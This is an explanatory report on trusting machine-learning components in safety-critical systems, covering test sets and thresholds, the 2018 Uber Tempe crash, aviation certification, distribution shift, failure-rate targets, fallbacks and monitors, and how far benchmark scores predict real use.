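# Machine Learning in High-Stakes Systems: Testing, Auditing and Realistic Claims About Capability

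## Why learned components are hard to trust in critical systems

In machine learning, a computer adjusts a program until it fits a collection of examples. A learned component is a part of a system that gets its behaviour from this process rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Engineers now build learned components into medical imaging, traffic control, self-driving cars, aircraft electronics and mobile robots.

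Many high-stakes systems are safety-critical, meaning that a failure could cause death, injury or serious damage. Flight controls, ventilators and train brakes are older examples. In a security-critical system, a failure could let an attacker do serious harm, as when an airport scanner misses a weapon. No system of either kind is free of risk. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines a system as safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates. Risk here combines how often harm occurs with how severe it is.

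### Training, testing and the threshold

A pedestrian detector, for example, is a component that receives camera images and signals when someone is in the road. Its developers collect many images, and people label each one "pedestrian" or "no pedestrian". The model is a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs the model on the labelled images, measures the errors with a formula called the loss function, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss. It repeats this until the loss stops falling, without anyone writing down what a pedestrian looks like.

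A model can fit its training images well and still do badly on others, so developers keep some labelled images out of training as a test set. They use the error rate on this set to estimate the error rate on new images, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the test images resemble the new ones. *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (Kuwajima, Yasuoka and Nakae, 2019) points out that developers usually split a single dataset into training and test sets. The test set therefore resembles the training set, but developers don't know how closely it resembles what the car will encounter on the road.

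The model gives each image a score, say between 0 and 1, and the system reports a detection when the score is above a threshold the developers choose. The detector misses a pedestrian when an image containing one scores below the threshold, and it raises a false alarm when an image without one scores above it. Suppose the test set holds 1,000 images with a pedestrian and 9,000 without. At a threshold of 0.5, the detector might miss 50 pedestrians and raise 90 false alarms. At 0.2, it might miss only 10 but raise 900 false alarms. The lower threshold reduces overall accuracy from 98.6 to 90.9 percent, but the detector misses a fifth as many pedestrians. The model is the same at both thresholds, and the choice between them depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

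### The model and the system around it

In a self-driving car, the detector reports objects but does not control the brakes. Other software tracks the objects, predicts where they will go and decides what the car should do, and a human may stand by to take over. The difference between the model and this larger system matters a good deal when something goes wrong.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. At that speed, a car braking within Uber's limits stops in about three and a half seconds. But the perception software labelled her a vehicle, then an unknown object, then alternated between the two before settling for a while on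 a bicycle. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane. It also did not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk was heading anywhere. Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators as saying that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

The software did not predict that the pedestrian would be in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, a delay Uber had introduced because the company feared that false alarms would cause violent, needless manoeuvres. The only remaining safeguard was a lone operator, whose phone was streaming a television show.

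The unstable labels were a perception fault, but the lost tracking history, the one-second delay and the reliance on one unmonitored person came from decisions about the system's design. A different decision on any of these might have saved her, even with the same detector.

### How conventional software earns trust

Engineers had ways of building trustworthy software long before machine learning, and aviation has some of the strictest. They begin by identifying hazards and assessing how likely and how severe each one is. From these they derive safety requirements, some of them numerical. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a proposal for certifying AI statistically, gives the example of flight control, which must fail no more than once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour).

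The standard for airborne software, DO-178C, governs how engineers turn requirements into code. A requirement might state that a warning sounds when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its wheels up. An engineer writes a design and a few lines of code to meet it, and records the links so that every requirement can be traced to code and every piece of code to a requirement. Reviewers check the code against the requirement. Testers write tests from the requirements and measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests exercised. Code that no test has reached suggests that a test is missing or that no requirement calls for that code. Finally, the developers compile the evidence. In many industries they present it as an assurance case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

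Methods like these, along with much else in aviation, have made commercial jets very safe. In 2022 their fatality risk was 0.11 per million flights. The National Academies calculate that, at this rate, a person could take one flight a day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident.

### Which steps fail

Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) found in *An Analysis of ISO 26262* that the main safety standard for car electronics and software assumes a complete specification of each component. Nobody can write one for a component that recognises pedestrians. Engineers can state parts of it, for instance that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall, but the rest of the concept comes from examples. The training data therefore serve as the specification, and they are always incomplete because no one can collect every combination of street, weather, clothing and posture. For inputs that fall between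 the examples, safety depends on the assumption that similar inputs will produce suitably similar outputs.

One aviation case suggests that the lack of a specification is a bigger obstacle to trust than the use of a neural network. The collision-avoidance system ACAS X takes its advice for each encounter from a precomputed table that is too large for the computers on present aircraft. A neural network can compress the table, and engineers can check the network against every entry because the table is itself the specification, whereas a pedestrian detector has no such table. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of compression on two simplified versions of ACAS X. In the best configurations, the networks reproduced at least 97 percent of the entries, and a small lookup table supplied the right answer for the rest. The combined system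 is correct at every point of the table's grid, but not provably correct between those points.

In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at three aerospace companies, note that a network's parameters have no meaning a human can read, so there is little to trace to a requirement. Test coverage also becomes useless, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree and a single test can score 100 percent.

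Learned components still make errors after successful training. The National Academies describe a 5 percent error rate on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition benchmark, as excellent, and compare it with the 10⁻⁹ failure rate that standards expect of critical subsystems. The comparison is loose because the first figure counts errors per image and the second applies to a whole subsystem. A car that processes many frames a second can also recover from an error on one of them, but errors tend to persist across successive frames. The software in Tempe tracked the woman for more than five seconds and never labelled her a pedestrian. The committee thinks it is essentially impossible to close the gap by statistical learning alone, so the surrounding system has to handle the component's errors.

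Large models are difficult to review because their internal workings are hard to understand. The committee describes a classifier for bears and dogs that treated snow in the background as evidence of a bear. A reviewer would have found a rule about snow in conventional code, but in a network the rule is spread over many parameters. Testing could have missed the problem too, since the rule would have raised the classifier's score on a test set full of bears in snow.

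Learned components are also harder to maintain. An engineer who edits one function in a conventional program can work out what depends on it and retest that part, but retraining can affect any part of a model's behavior. Salay and colleagues observe that training can produce a different model even on the same data, and that a slightly different training set can rearrange a network's internal structure arbitrarily. A retrained detector that finds more pedestrians at night may have begun to miss cyclists at noon, so the old test results are weak evidence about the new version.

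An earlier aviation study, quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026), describes the link between requirements and implementation in learned components as "statistical rather than deterministic". This explains the difficulty of trusting them better than randomness, which some writers blame. *Fifty Years*, which compares aviation certification with AI governance, calls their output non-deterministic by design. That holds for systems that draw their answers partly at random, as many chatbots do, but a detector with fixed parameters will normally give the same output for the same image every time. Bezzecchi and colleagues likewise insist that the outputs are neither random nor unpredictable. Repeating a test on one image will confirm the detector's output for that image without showing how it will handle the next one.

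Some established techniques still work for learned components. Salay and colleagues reviewed the 75 software techniques in the car standard and found that those that treat a component as a closed box, such as testing at boundary values, mostly carry over unchanged. Code walk-throughs need adapting, and rules about variable names have no counterpart.

Aviation regulators have responded by keeping learned components out of the most dangerous functions. Aviation ranks software by the harm its failure could do, from level A (catastrophic) down to E. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the European regulator EASA will at first accept no learned component at level A or B, and a trial with the US regulator concerned a level D function that only suggests cruising altitudes to the pilot. EASA (2026) also told aviation authorities that the introduction of AI "cannot lower safety expectations". SAE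 International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) outlines the draft industry standard, which goes no higher than level C and covers only models that learn from labelled data before deployment and do not change afterwards. The drafters had aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but the page of the responsible working group, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a new target date of 31 December 2026.

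### Distribution shift

A test result describes how a model performed under the conditions of the test. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train and test a model and the data it receives in use. The National Academies give three causes of this shift.

A learned component can be unreliable when its training data contain few or no examples of some of the places, users or circumstances in which it is meant to work. A sign recogniser trained on clear images of stop signs, for example, will have difficulty with signs in harsh conditions. Developers also often simulate events that are too rare or too dangerous to record, and the simulated scenes differ from real ones in ways that can affect the model.

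The remaining cause is a change in how often each kind of case occurs. Training lowers the overall error rate, so it tends to favor accuracy on common cases over accuracy on rare ones. Suppose a model for reading scans errs on 1 percent of common cases and 20 percent of rare ones. In the university hospital that supplied the training data, rare cases make up 2 percent of the total, and the model errs on about 1.4 percent overall. In a rural hospital where those same kinds of cases make up 30 percent, the same model errs on 6.7 percent, even though its training data included every kind of case.

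Tests by the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) show how small a change can matter. In its standard test of automatic braking, the pedestrian dummy wears a black shirt and blue trousers. For IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025), researchers tried other outfits, including one with reflective strips on the limbs like those road workers wear, and drove three 2023 cars at the dummy at 25 mph. A Honda CR-V and a Mazda CX-5 did not slow at all when the dummy wore the strips, under any lighting. A Subaru Forester avoided the dummy in every run but one. The Honda had earned an "advanced" night-time rating in the standard test. The institute could not say why the Honda and Mazda systems failed. Its researcher suspected that the moving strips had confused the sensors, but a gap in the training data would produce much the same test results.

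One remedy is to have the system switch itself off outside its operating conditions, but it must then detect when it has left them. A car meant for clear weather, for example, must detect fog, and if it uses a learned component to do so, that component will also make errors.

### Accidents and attacks

Inputs that make a system fail can arise by accident, but an attacker can also search for them and present them on purpose. The National Academies reproduce a well-known demonstration on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The classifier labels a photograph of a school bus correctly, but labels it an ostrich after changes to the pixels that people cannot see. Researchers have also fooled vision systems with stickers on real objects.

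Some image patterns that make a learned vision component fail would almost never arise from camera noise, so they barely affect the accident rate. But an attacker who has found such a pattern can use it every time. A low error rate on ordinary data is therefore no evidence that the component is secure, and resistance to attack needs separate tests.

### Four kinds of failure

A component can also fail people for reasons that have little to do with error rates. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argued that critics and policymakers debate the ethics of AI products while assuming that the products work. They reviewed a public collection of more than 800 incidents and controversies, kept the 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed, and sorted the failures into four kinds.

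A task is impossible for any model when the data have no real connection with what the model is meant to predict. In 2020, for example, researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper on inferring criminality from a person's face. More images or a larger network would not have made the task possible.

Engineering failures occur while a system is being built. In 2011, for example, Idaho set out to use a formula to calculate Medicaid assistance limits for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. The developers had to discard two-thirds of their historical records because of errors and nonsensical entries, and they based the formula on the rest. Some recipients had their assistance cut drastically, and the flaws came to light only after a court ordered the state to disclose the method.

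Systems fail after deployment when they meet conditions their makers had not prepared for. For example, Google's search engine, which used a language model that handled negation badly, answered a query about what to do during a seizure with a list of things not to do.

Failures of communication concern what sellers tell buyers. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition, at its default threshold, and it matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should set the threshold at 95 or 99 percent. But Amazon had used 80 or 85 percent when promoting the service, and at least one police customer said it had not known that the default needed changing.

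Raji and colleagues chose their cases because they were failures, so the collection does not show how often AI products fail. The paper also dates from 2022, and models have become far more capable since then, which makes its cases a poor guide to current technology. Better language models are much less likely to make mistakes like the seizure answer. Progress helps less with the other three cases. A stronger model still cannot infer a criminal record from a face or recover information lost from corrupt records, and a police department that does not know the threshold exists will leave it at the seller's setting.

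## Defining the task, the operating conditions and the tolerable failure rate

To judge whether a learned component is good enough, engineers need to know what it has to do, where it will do it and how often it may fail. They settle these points for the whole system before considering the component. This section uses the example of a driverless shuttle that carries visitors around a hospital campus and relies on a learned detector to report pedestrians. The shuttle and its figures are invented, but the steps are the usual ones.

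### Hazards

A hazard is a circumstance that could lead to harm. Vincent (2021), in *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, reduces a safety assessment to seven questions. They begin with what the system is and does, then cover what can go wrong and why, and end with whether the risk is acceptable.

To find out what can go wrong, engineers can ask what would happen if each output of each part were late, wrong or missing. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes this technique and suggests extra prompts for AI, such as whether an output is a lie or shows bias. On the shuttle, a late report of a pedestrian delays braking, and a false report causes a sudden stop, which could throw a standing passenger to the floor. Engineers also trace each part's possible faults to their effects (failure mode and effects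 analysis) and trace each accident back to the combinations of faults that could cause it (fault tree analysis).

Some hazards arise when every part works as its designers intended. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency responders, often without any collision. The hospital's list of hazards would likewise include a shuttle that stops safely but blocks the ambulance entrance.

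The list will still be incomplete. In another San Francisco case, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw them under a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged the victim several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such an event. They also argue that new strange cases do not become rare as engineers collect more of them, so a team should expect to add hazards after the system enters service.

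The team then rates each hazard by how severe the harm would be and how often it is likely to occur. Hitting a pedestrian or delaying an ambulance could kill someone, while most needless stops would only annoy the passengers. The likelihoods depend on where and when the shuttle runs.

### Operating conditions

The European Union's rules for approving fully automated vehicles show how detailed a description of operating conditions has to be. The manufacturer must state the maximum speed, the type of road, the countries or areas, and the necessary road and weather conditions, such as the absence of snow. An annex lists things the vehicle may meet, including animals, debris and stray shopping carts. Pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, whom Uber's designers had not provided for in Tempe, have a separate entry from those who cross inside one.

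The description of operating conditions might limit the shuttle to campus roads, speeds up to 15 mph, and daylight without fog or snow. It should also cover the people the shuttle will encounter, because a hospital has many visitors on crutches and in wheelchairs, and the ordinary street scenes used to train a detector may include few of them. For a learned component that analyzes medical scans, the description would instead cover the makes of scanner and the ages of the patients.

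The National Academies recommend dividing the operating conditions into scenarios, such as turning right across a crosswalk in the rain, and setting a separate accuracy target for each. A system could meet a single average target despite poor results on wheelchair users if it did well on everyone else. Separate targets also let the team require higher accuracy in the scenarios where an error would do the most harm.

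### The tolerable failure rate

Aviation has a published scale for how often a failure may occur, given its severity. The US version is in the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance document *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest acceptable frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
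| Major | Significant loss of safety margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin, a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million flight hours |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion flight hours |

The last figure goes back to the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s the British authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that a tenth of them came from the aircraft's systems. It concluded that systems should cause fewer than one severe accident in 10 million hours. Adding up every possible cause to check this was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 failure conditions that could lead to catastrophe, and gave each an equal share:

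10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per hour

Vincent starts instead from four accidents per million hours in the 1970s. A tenth of that is four per 10 million hours, and regulators who wanted an improvement set the objective at one per 10 million. Either way, the one-in-a-billion figure is based on a rough accident statistic and two round assumptions. The FAA keeps it because aircraft designed to meet it have proved acceptably safe in service.

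The FAA also warns that meeting the numerical target is not enough. As a rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is calculated to be. A designer therefore could not design an airliner that an error in one learned component could bring down, no matter how good the component's test record.

There is no agreed tolerable failure rate for driverless cars. Bloomfield and Rushby start with US roads, where about 40,000 people die each year and a little over ten fatal accidents occur per billion miles. A target of one death per billion miles would make driverless cars roughly ten times safer than human drivers. At an average of 30 mph, that is about three deaths per 100 million hours. But Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, thought the public would not accept driverless cars causing even a tenth of Germany's 3,200 annual road deaths. Bloomfield and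 Rushby conclude that driverless cars may have to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer than human drivers, a target about as strict as that for airliners.

Regulators have so far preferred to describe acceptable risk in words rather than numbers. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the United Nations regulation of June 2026 requires manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. A law firm's summary, Shoosmiths' *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, describes the standard as being at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Engineers have to turn this standard into a number before it can guide a design.

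Suppose the hospital decides that its shuttles may seriously injure a pedestrian no more than once in a million operating hours, whatever the cause. Five shuttles running ten hours a day would take about 55 years to reach a million hours.

### What the learned component must achieve

The team now divides this allowance among the detector, brakes, steering, planning software and maintenance. Suppose the detector gets a tenth, so that missed pedestrians may cause one serious injury in 10 million hours. If someone steps into a shuttle's path twice an hour, there will be 20 million encounters in that time. If the team assumes that every miss causes a serious injury, it can tolerate one miss in 20 million encounters.

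The tolerable failure rate here is set per encounter, but developers usually report errors per image. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, a NASA report by Agogino, Brat and colleagues (2024), notes that the usual performance measures for models do not readily relate to safety objectives. The shuttle can recover from a miss on one image but not from a long run of misses, so the requirement has to state how early the detector must report a pedestrian and for how long it may lose them.

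The encounters also have to occur in the right proportions. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, write the error rate as a sum over all possible inputs x:

error rate = Σ (1 if the model is wrong on x, otherwise 0) × (probability of x in use)

When the probabilities match actual use, this sum equals the probability of failure on demand, a standard measure in safety engineering. The sum may be far from the failure rate on the campus if the probabilities come from a test set chosen for convenience.

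### Base rates and thresholds

A detector can meet any limit on misses by raising an alarm every time, so the requirement also needs a limit on false alarms. The number of false alarms users face depends on the base rate, which is how often the thing they are looking for occurs.

Consider a checkpoint that screens 10,000 people a day, one of whom carries a weapon. The scanner detects 95 percent of weapons and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of unarmed people. Of the 9,999 unarmed people, about 500 set it off. The armed person sets it off on 19 days out of 20, which averages 0.95 real alarms a day. The share of alarms that are real is

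0.95 / (0.95 + 500) ≈ 0.2 percent

This would be easy to miss in a trial. If testers sent 100 armed and 100 unarmed volunteers through the same scanner, 95 of its 100 alarms would be real. The scanner's error rates are the same in both places, but weapons are 5,000 times as common in the trial.

Moving the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The table assumes that the scanner's scores for armed and for unarmed people follow two bell curves of equal width, placed so that one threshold gives the 95 and 5 percent above.

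| Threshold | Weapons detected | Weapons missed per year | False alarms per day | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 99% | 4 | about 1,700 | 0.06% |
| As above | 95% | 18 | 500 | 0.2% |
| Higher | 83% | 61 | 100 | 0.8% |
| Highest | 58% | 154 | 10 | 5% |

Even the highest threshold produces about 17 false alarms for every real one, and at that threshold the scanner misses two weapons in five. No threshold keeps both misses and false alarms low, so achieving both requires a better model, a better sensor or a second check on people who set off the scanner. If a search takes two minutes, 500 false alarms a day take up about 17 hours of staff time, which the operator can weigh against the 43 extra weapons a year that would get through at the next threshold up.

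The same arithmetic applies to cars, because most images from a car's camera show nobody in its path. Even if a detector has a low false-alarm rate per image, most of its alarms can therefore be false. Uber added the one-second braking delay to suppress needless manoeuvres caused by such alarms.

### Lowering what the design asks of the model

One missed pedestrian in 20 million is a very demanding requirement. The team can relax it by changing the rest of the system, and the cheapest changes often don't involve software. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle that would not need sophisticated learned perception if it ran on an isolated track. A fence along the hospital's route might cut encounters with pedestrians from two an hour to one in 1,000 hours. The detector could then miss one pedestrian in 10,000 without causing more injuries than before.

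A fallback is a simpler system or a safe state that takes over when the learned component fails or has low confidence. Suppose the shuttle also has a radar that applies the brakes when anything solid is close ahead, preventing 99 percent of the injuries that the detector's misses would otherwise cause. The detector's tolerable miss rate then rises 100-fold, to one in 200,000 encounters without the fence or one in 100 with it.

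A monitor checks the learned component's outputs and overrides those that break a rule. It works best when it can get the facts it needs without machine learning. For example, if an unmanned aircraft must stay inside a block of airspace, conventional navigation equipment can locate it and conventional guidance can turn it back. The aircraft then stays inside the boundary however unreliable the learned controller is.

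Monitoring is harder when the system has to perceive the danger. Many proposed monitors for driverless cars check each planned manoeuvre against a list of nearby objects. If the monitor and the planner share one list and a pedestrian is missing from it, the monitor will approve a manoeuvre that hits the pedestrian. The monitor therefore needs its own sensors or its own way of interpreting sensor data.

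Simple backups can also be crude. A car's main system might recognise a cardboard box on the road and prepare to drive over it, but the emergency brake then detects an obstruction and stops the car violently. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding an intermediate layer that treats the box as an unknown object and changes lanes early. The idea comes from nuclear power stations, where a limitation system tries to bring the plant back within safe bounds before the shutdown system has to act. This reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, but the safety guarantee depends only on the shutdown system.

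A system that is merely uncertain can often delay its decision while it gathers more information. The National Academies describe a car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. It should slow down and move closer, and at night turn up its headlights, until it can identify the object. This works because slowing down makes a car safer. An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, so its fallback has to keep it flying.

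### Detecting the edge of the operating conditions

These calculations all assume the shuttle stays within its operating conditions, so it must be able to detect fog and not drive in it. As the National Academies warn, the fog detector may itself be a machine-learning model, in which case the calculations must also include its errors.

Suppose fog covers the campus for 1 percent of operating hours and the fog detector misses it 2 percent of the time. The shuttle then spends two of every 10,000 operating hours driving in undetected fog. If it injures one pedestrian per 1,000 hours of driving in fog, undetected fog causes two injuries per 10 million operating hours, which is twice the allowance for missed pedestrians. Lowering the detector's threshold would catch more fog but would also strand passengers on clear days.

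To train such a detector, developers try to collect examples of every way the system could leave its operating conditions, such as thin fog, thick fog, smoke, dusk, or a camera covered in spray. The detector's measured error rate is valid only if these examples resemble the departures that will happen in use, and the National Academies say nobody can check this before deployment. Designers can avoid part of the problem by choosing limits that simple instruments can verify. For example, a satellite receiver can confirm that the shuttle is on the campus, and a clock can confirm that it is daytime.

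New objects, such as a delivery robot on the hospital path, also appear within the operating conditions. The National Academies want each learned component to have a novelty detector that raises an alarm when an input is unlike the training data. This is difficult because a network trained to tell people from vehicles learns the features that separate those two groups and may ignore the rest. A new object that differs from both only in the ignored features will look like the training data.

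### Failures that share a cause

The radar brake made the requirement 100 times looser, assuming the brake and the detector fail independently. Designers often rely on this assumption, and it is easy to get wrong.

If two channels each fail once in 1,000 uses and their failures are independent, both fail together with probability 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or once in a million uses. But if 5 percent of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both, shared causes alone produce 0.05 × 1/1,000, or 50 joint failures per million uses. Coincidences between the remaining failures add about 0.9, bringing the total to about 51 per million. That is roughly 50 times the rate for independent failures.

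If even 1 percent of failures share a cause, the pair fails about 11 times as often as it would if the channels were independent. Shared causes also reduce the benefit of improving the channels. When 5 percent of failures share a cause, making each channel ten times more reliable makes the pair only about ten times more reliable, compared with a hundred times for independent channels.

The shuttle's safety depends on how often the radar brake fails in the encounters that the detector has already missed. A brake that fails in 1 percent of all encounters might fail in 20 percent of those, because a person half hidden behind a parked van is hard for both systems to detect. The detector's miss rate would then have to be one-twentieth of what the earlier calculation allowed. A backup can also have blind spots of its own, as when the brakes of the Honda and the Mazda did not respond to a dummy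 in reflective strips.

The FAA asks manufacturers to investigate whether systems fail independently rather than assume it. Manufacturers look for equipment installed so close together that one fault can spread, outside events such as fire, lightning or a bird strike that could damage several systems at once, and shared errors in design, manufacture or maintenance. Two learned components can also fail together because they share training images, labelling mistakes or a dirty camera, even if their network architectures differ.

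Bloomfield and Rushby accept that varied components usually make a system more reliable, but see no feasible way to show by testing that their failures are independent enough for critical systems. They would therefore base the safety claim on a conventionally engineered backup, and use two learned channels to reduce how often that backup is needed. This cautious approach leaves the designer with a problem wherever no conventional backup can do the job.

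### Deciding against a learned component

Sometimes machine learning is the wrong choice. The clearest case is when the data have no real connection with what the model should predict, as in predicting criminality from faces. The case is nearly as clear when engineers can write down the rule. Bensalem and colleagues say a main reason to use machine learning in a critical system is that the function can't be programmed. A speed limiter, for example, needs no training data, and conventional methods give much stronger evidence that it works.

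A third reason is that training may not be able to meet the requirement. The National Academies recommend plotting a learning curve, which shows how accuracy improves as the training set grows, and using it to estimate how much data a target would require. Suppose the shuttle's detector misses 1 percent of pedestrians after training on 100,000 encounters, and each hundredfold increase in data cuts the misses tenfold. With a truly independent radar brake but no fence, the target was one miss in 200,000, which would take about 400 billion encounters to reach. With both the brake and the fence, the detector already meets its target, so the hospital should either build the fence or drop the project.

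The team should also stop if it cannot describe the operating conditions, if the system has no safe state to fall back on, or if users could not cope with the false alarms at the real base rate. For some uses, official advice already leans towards refusal. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published jointly by nine agencies from seven countries, covers the computers that run physical equipment in places such as power stations. *AI creates new security risks for OT networks, warns NSA* quotes the guidance as saying that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there. Government Technology reports that the guidance also advises organisations to assess whether their case justifies an AI tool at all. A plant operator would still need evidence of a failure rate low enough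 for the hazard, even though language models have improved a great deal since the advice appeared in December 2025.

Refusing to deploy a system does harm when the existing arrangement is worse. If a driving system could prevent a fifth of US road deaths, keeping it off the roads would allow about 8,000 avoidable deaths a year. If the estimate were wrong and the system were a fifth more dangerous than human drivers, adopting it everywhere would add about 8,000 deaths a year. The decision therefore depends on both the estimate and the quality of the evidence for it. A limited introduction can improve that evidence while exposing fewer people to the risk.

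A component that is too unreliable to replace a safeguard may still be worth adding to one. Tests by the American Automobile Association, which Bloomfield and Rushby cite, found that automatic emergency brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but useless against side-on collisions at intersections. Such a system could not replace the driver, but it makes a car with an attentive driver safer, as long as it rarely brakes unnecessarily.

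The checkpoint scanner is also much better than random selection at finding the armed person, even though 99.8 percent of its alarms are false. Staff can search only about 500 people a day. If they chose those people at random, they would search the armed person on one day in 20, compared with 19 days in 20 when they search the people the scanner flags.

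## Judging what a benchmark score says about the intended use

A team that needs a learned component can often buy one, and the seller will usually quote a test score. Suppose a company offers the hospital a detector that found 99 percent of the pedestrians in a public benchmark. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare models. The hospital cares about pedestrians on its own campus, so it has to work out how much the 99 percent tells it about them. It can ask these questions, in this order:

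1. What ability does the seller claim?
2. What do the test items require?
3. How did the benchmark's makers choose the items?
4. Could the model have seen them during training?
5. How did the testers score the answers?
6. What set-up did they use?
7. Has anyone shown that the score predicts results in use?

The answers bear on construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which nobody can observe directly.

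### The claimed ability and the test items

GSM8K, a widely used benchmark of school mathematics, is presented as a measure of multi-step mathematical reasoning, and its items relate fairly clearly to that claim. They are word problems that need basic arithmetic, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the right one. A high score is good evidence that a model can solve school word problems, but weaker evidence that it reasons well about anything else.

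Many benchmarks have only a loose link to the intended use. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, searched the proceedings of six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024 and found 445 articles that introduced a benchmark for language models. Twenty-nine experts coded the articles against a set of questions about validity. About 78 percent of the articles defined the ability they meant to test, but 48 percent of those definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning, so two benchmarks for it can test different things. Fewer than 10 percent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only about half the articles gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

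These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers coded the same article, they agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences.

Comparing scores can help show what a benchmark measures in practice, which reading the definitions can't. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They set aside eight benchmarks that separated the models poorly or had trouble with answer formats. They ranked the models from best to worst on each of the other 48, then calculated how closely each pair of rankings agreed. Two benchmarks for the same ability should rank the models in much the same order, and should agree more closely than benchmarks for different abilities.

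Model rankings on different bias benchmarks were often only weakly correlated, and so were rankings on different benchmarks for refusing harmful requests. Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other, so the two kinds may not measure separate abilities.

One item in BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. BBQ accuracy scores correlated more closely with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks.

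This doesn't prove that BBQ fails to measure bias. Better models may do better at nearly everything, and the analysis did not remove that effect. Bias may also have several parts that aren't necessarily correlated. Still, companies often report BBQ accuracy as their only bias result, and a buyer who cares about bias learns little from it. Other benchmarks did better. For example, OR-Bench, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests, fitted its own label better than it fitted any of the alternatives that Desai and colleagues tried.

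### Where the items came from

Benchmark items are a sample from a much larger set of possible tasks, and the sample can be unrepresentative. Bean and colleagues found that 12 percent of benchmarks relied entirely on convenience sampling, which means taking whatever data are easy to get, and another 27 percent relied on it in part. One of their examples is a benchmark that reuses questions from an exam that bans calculators. Those questions use numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a good score would not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

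On a test of only 100 items, two equally good models will often differ by several points through luck, and a seller can present that gap as an improvement. Only 16 percent of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests that would help a reader judge whether such a gap is due to chance.

Buyers can learn more if they ask for the result on every item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that developers should publish each item with the test conditions, the model's response and its score. The hospital could then count the wheelchair users in the detector's test images and see how many the detector missed. A detector could find 99 percent of 5,000 pedestrians and still miss all 50 wheelchair users among them.

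### Training-data contamination

Contamination occurs when the data used to train a model includes test items or close copies of them. This can happen without any intent to cheat, because language models learn from vast collections of internet text and many benchmarks are published online.

Suppose a model has seen 300 of a benchmark's 1,000 questions and answers those 300 correctly from memory. It gets 60 percent of the other 700 right, which is 420. It scores 72 percent on the benchmark but would score 60 percent on new questions. Memorization seems to have inflated scores on GSM8K too, because models did markedly worse on a newly written set of similar questions.

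Developers can also fit a model to a benchmark without training on it. If they try 50 versions and keep the one that scores best, they favour versions that happen to suit those items. The usual protection is to keep some items private and test on them later. A buyer can ask for the training data's cutoff date, the benchmark's release date, and the model's score on items written after the cutoff.

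### How the testers scored the answers

Multiple-choice answers are easy to score, while essays and long computer tasks need a judge, often another language model. Desai and colleagues found that two benchmarks' rankings of models agreed more when the benchmarks shared a scoring format than when they shared a subject. A score therefore partly measures how well a model suits the format.

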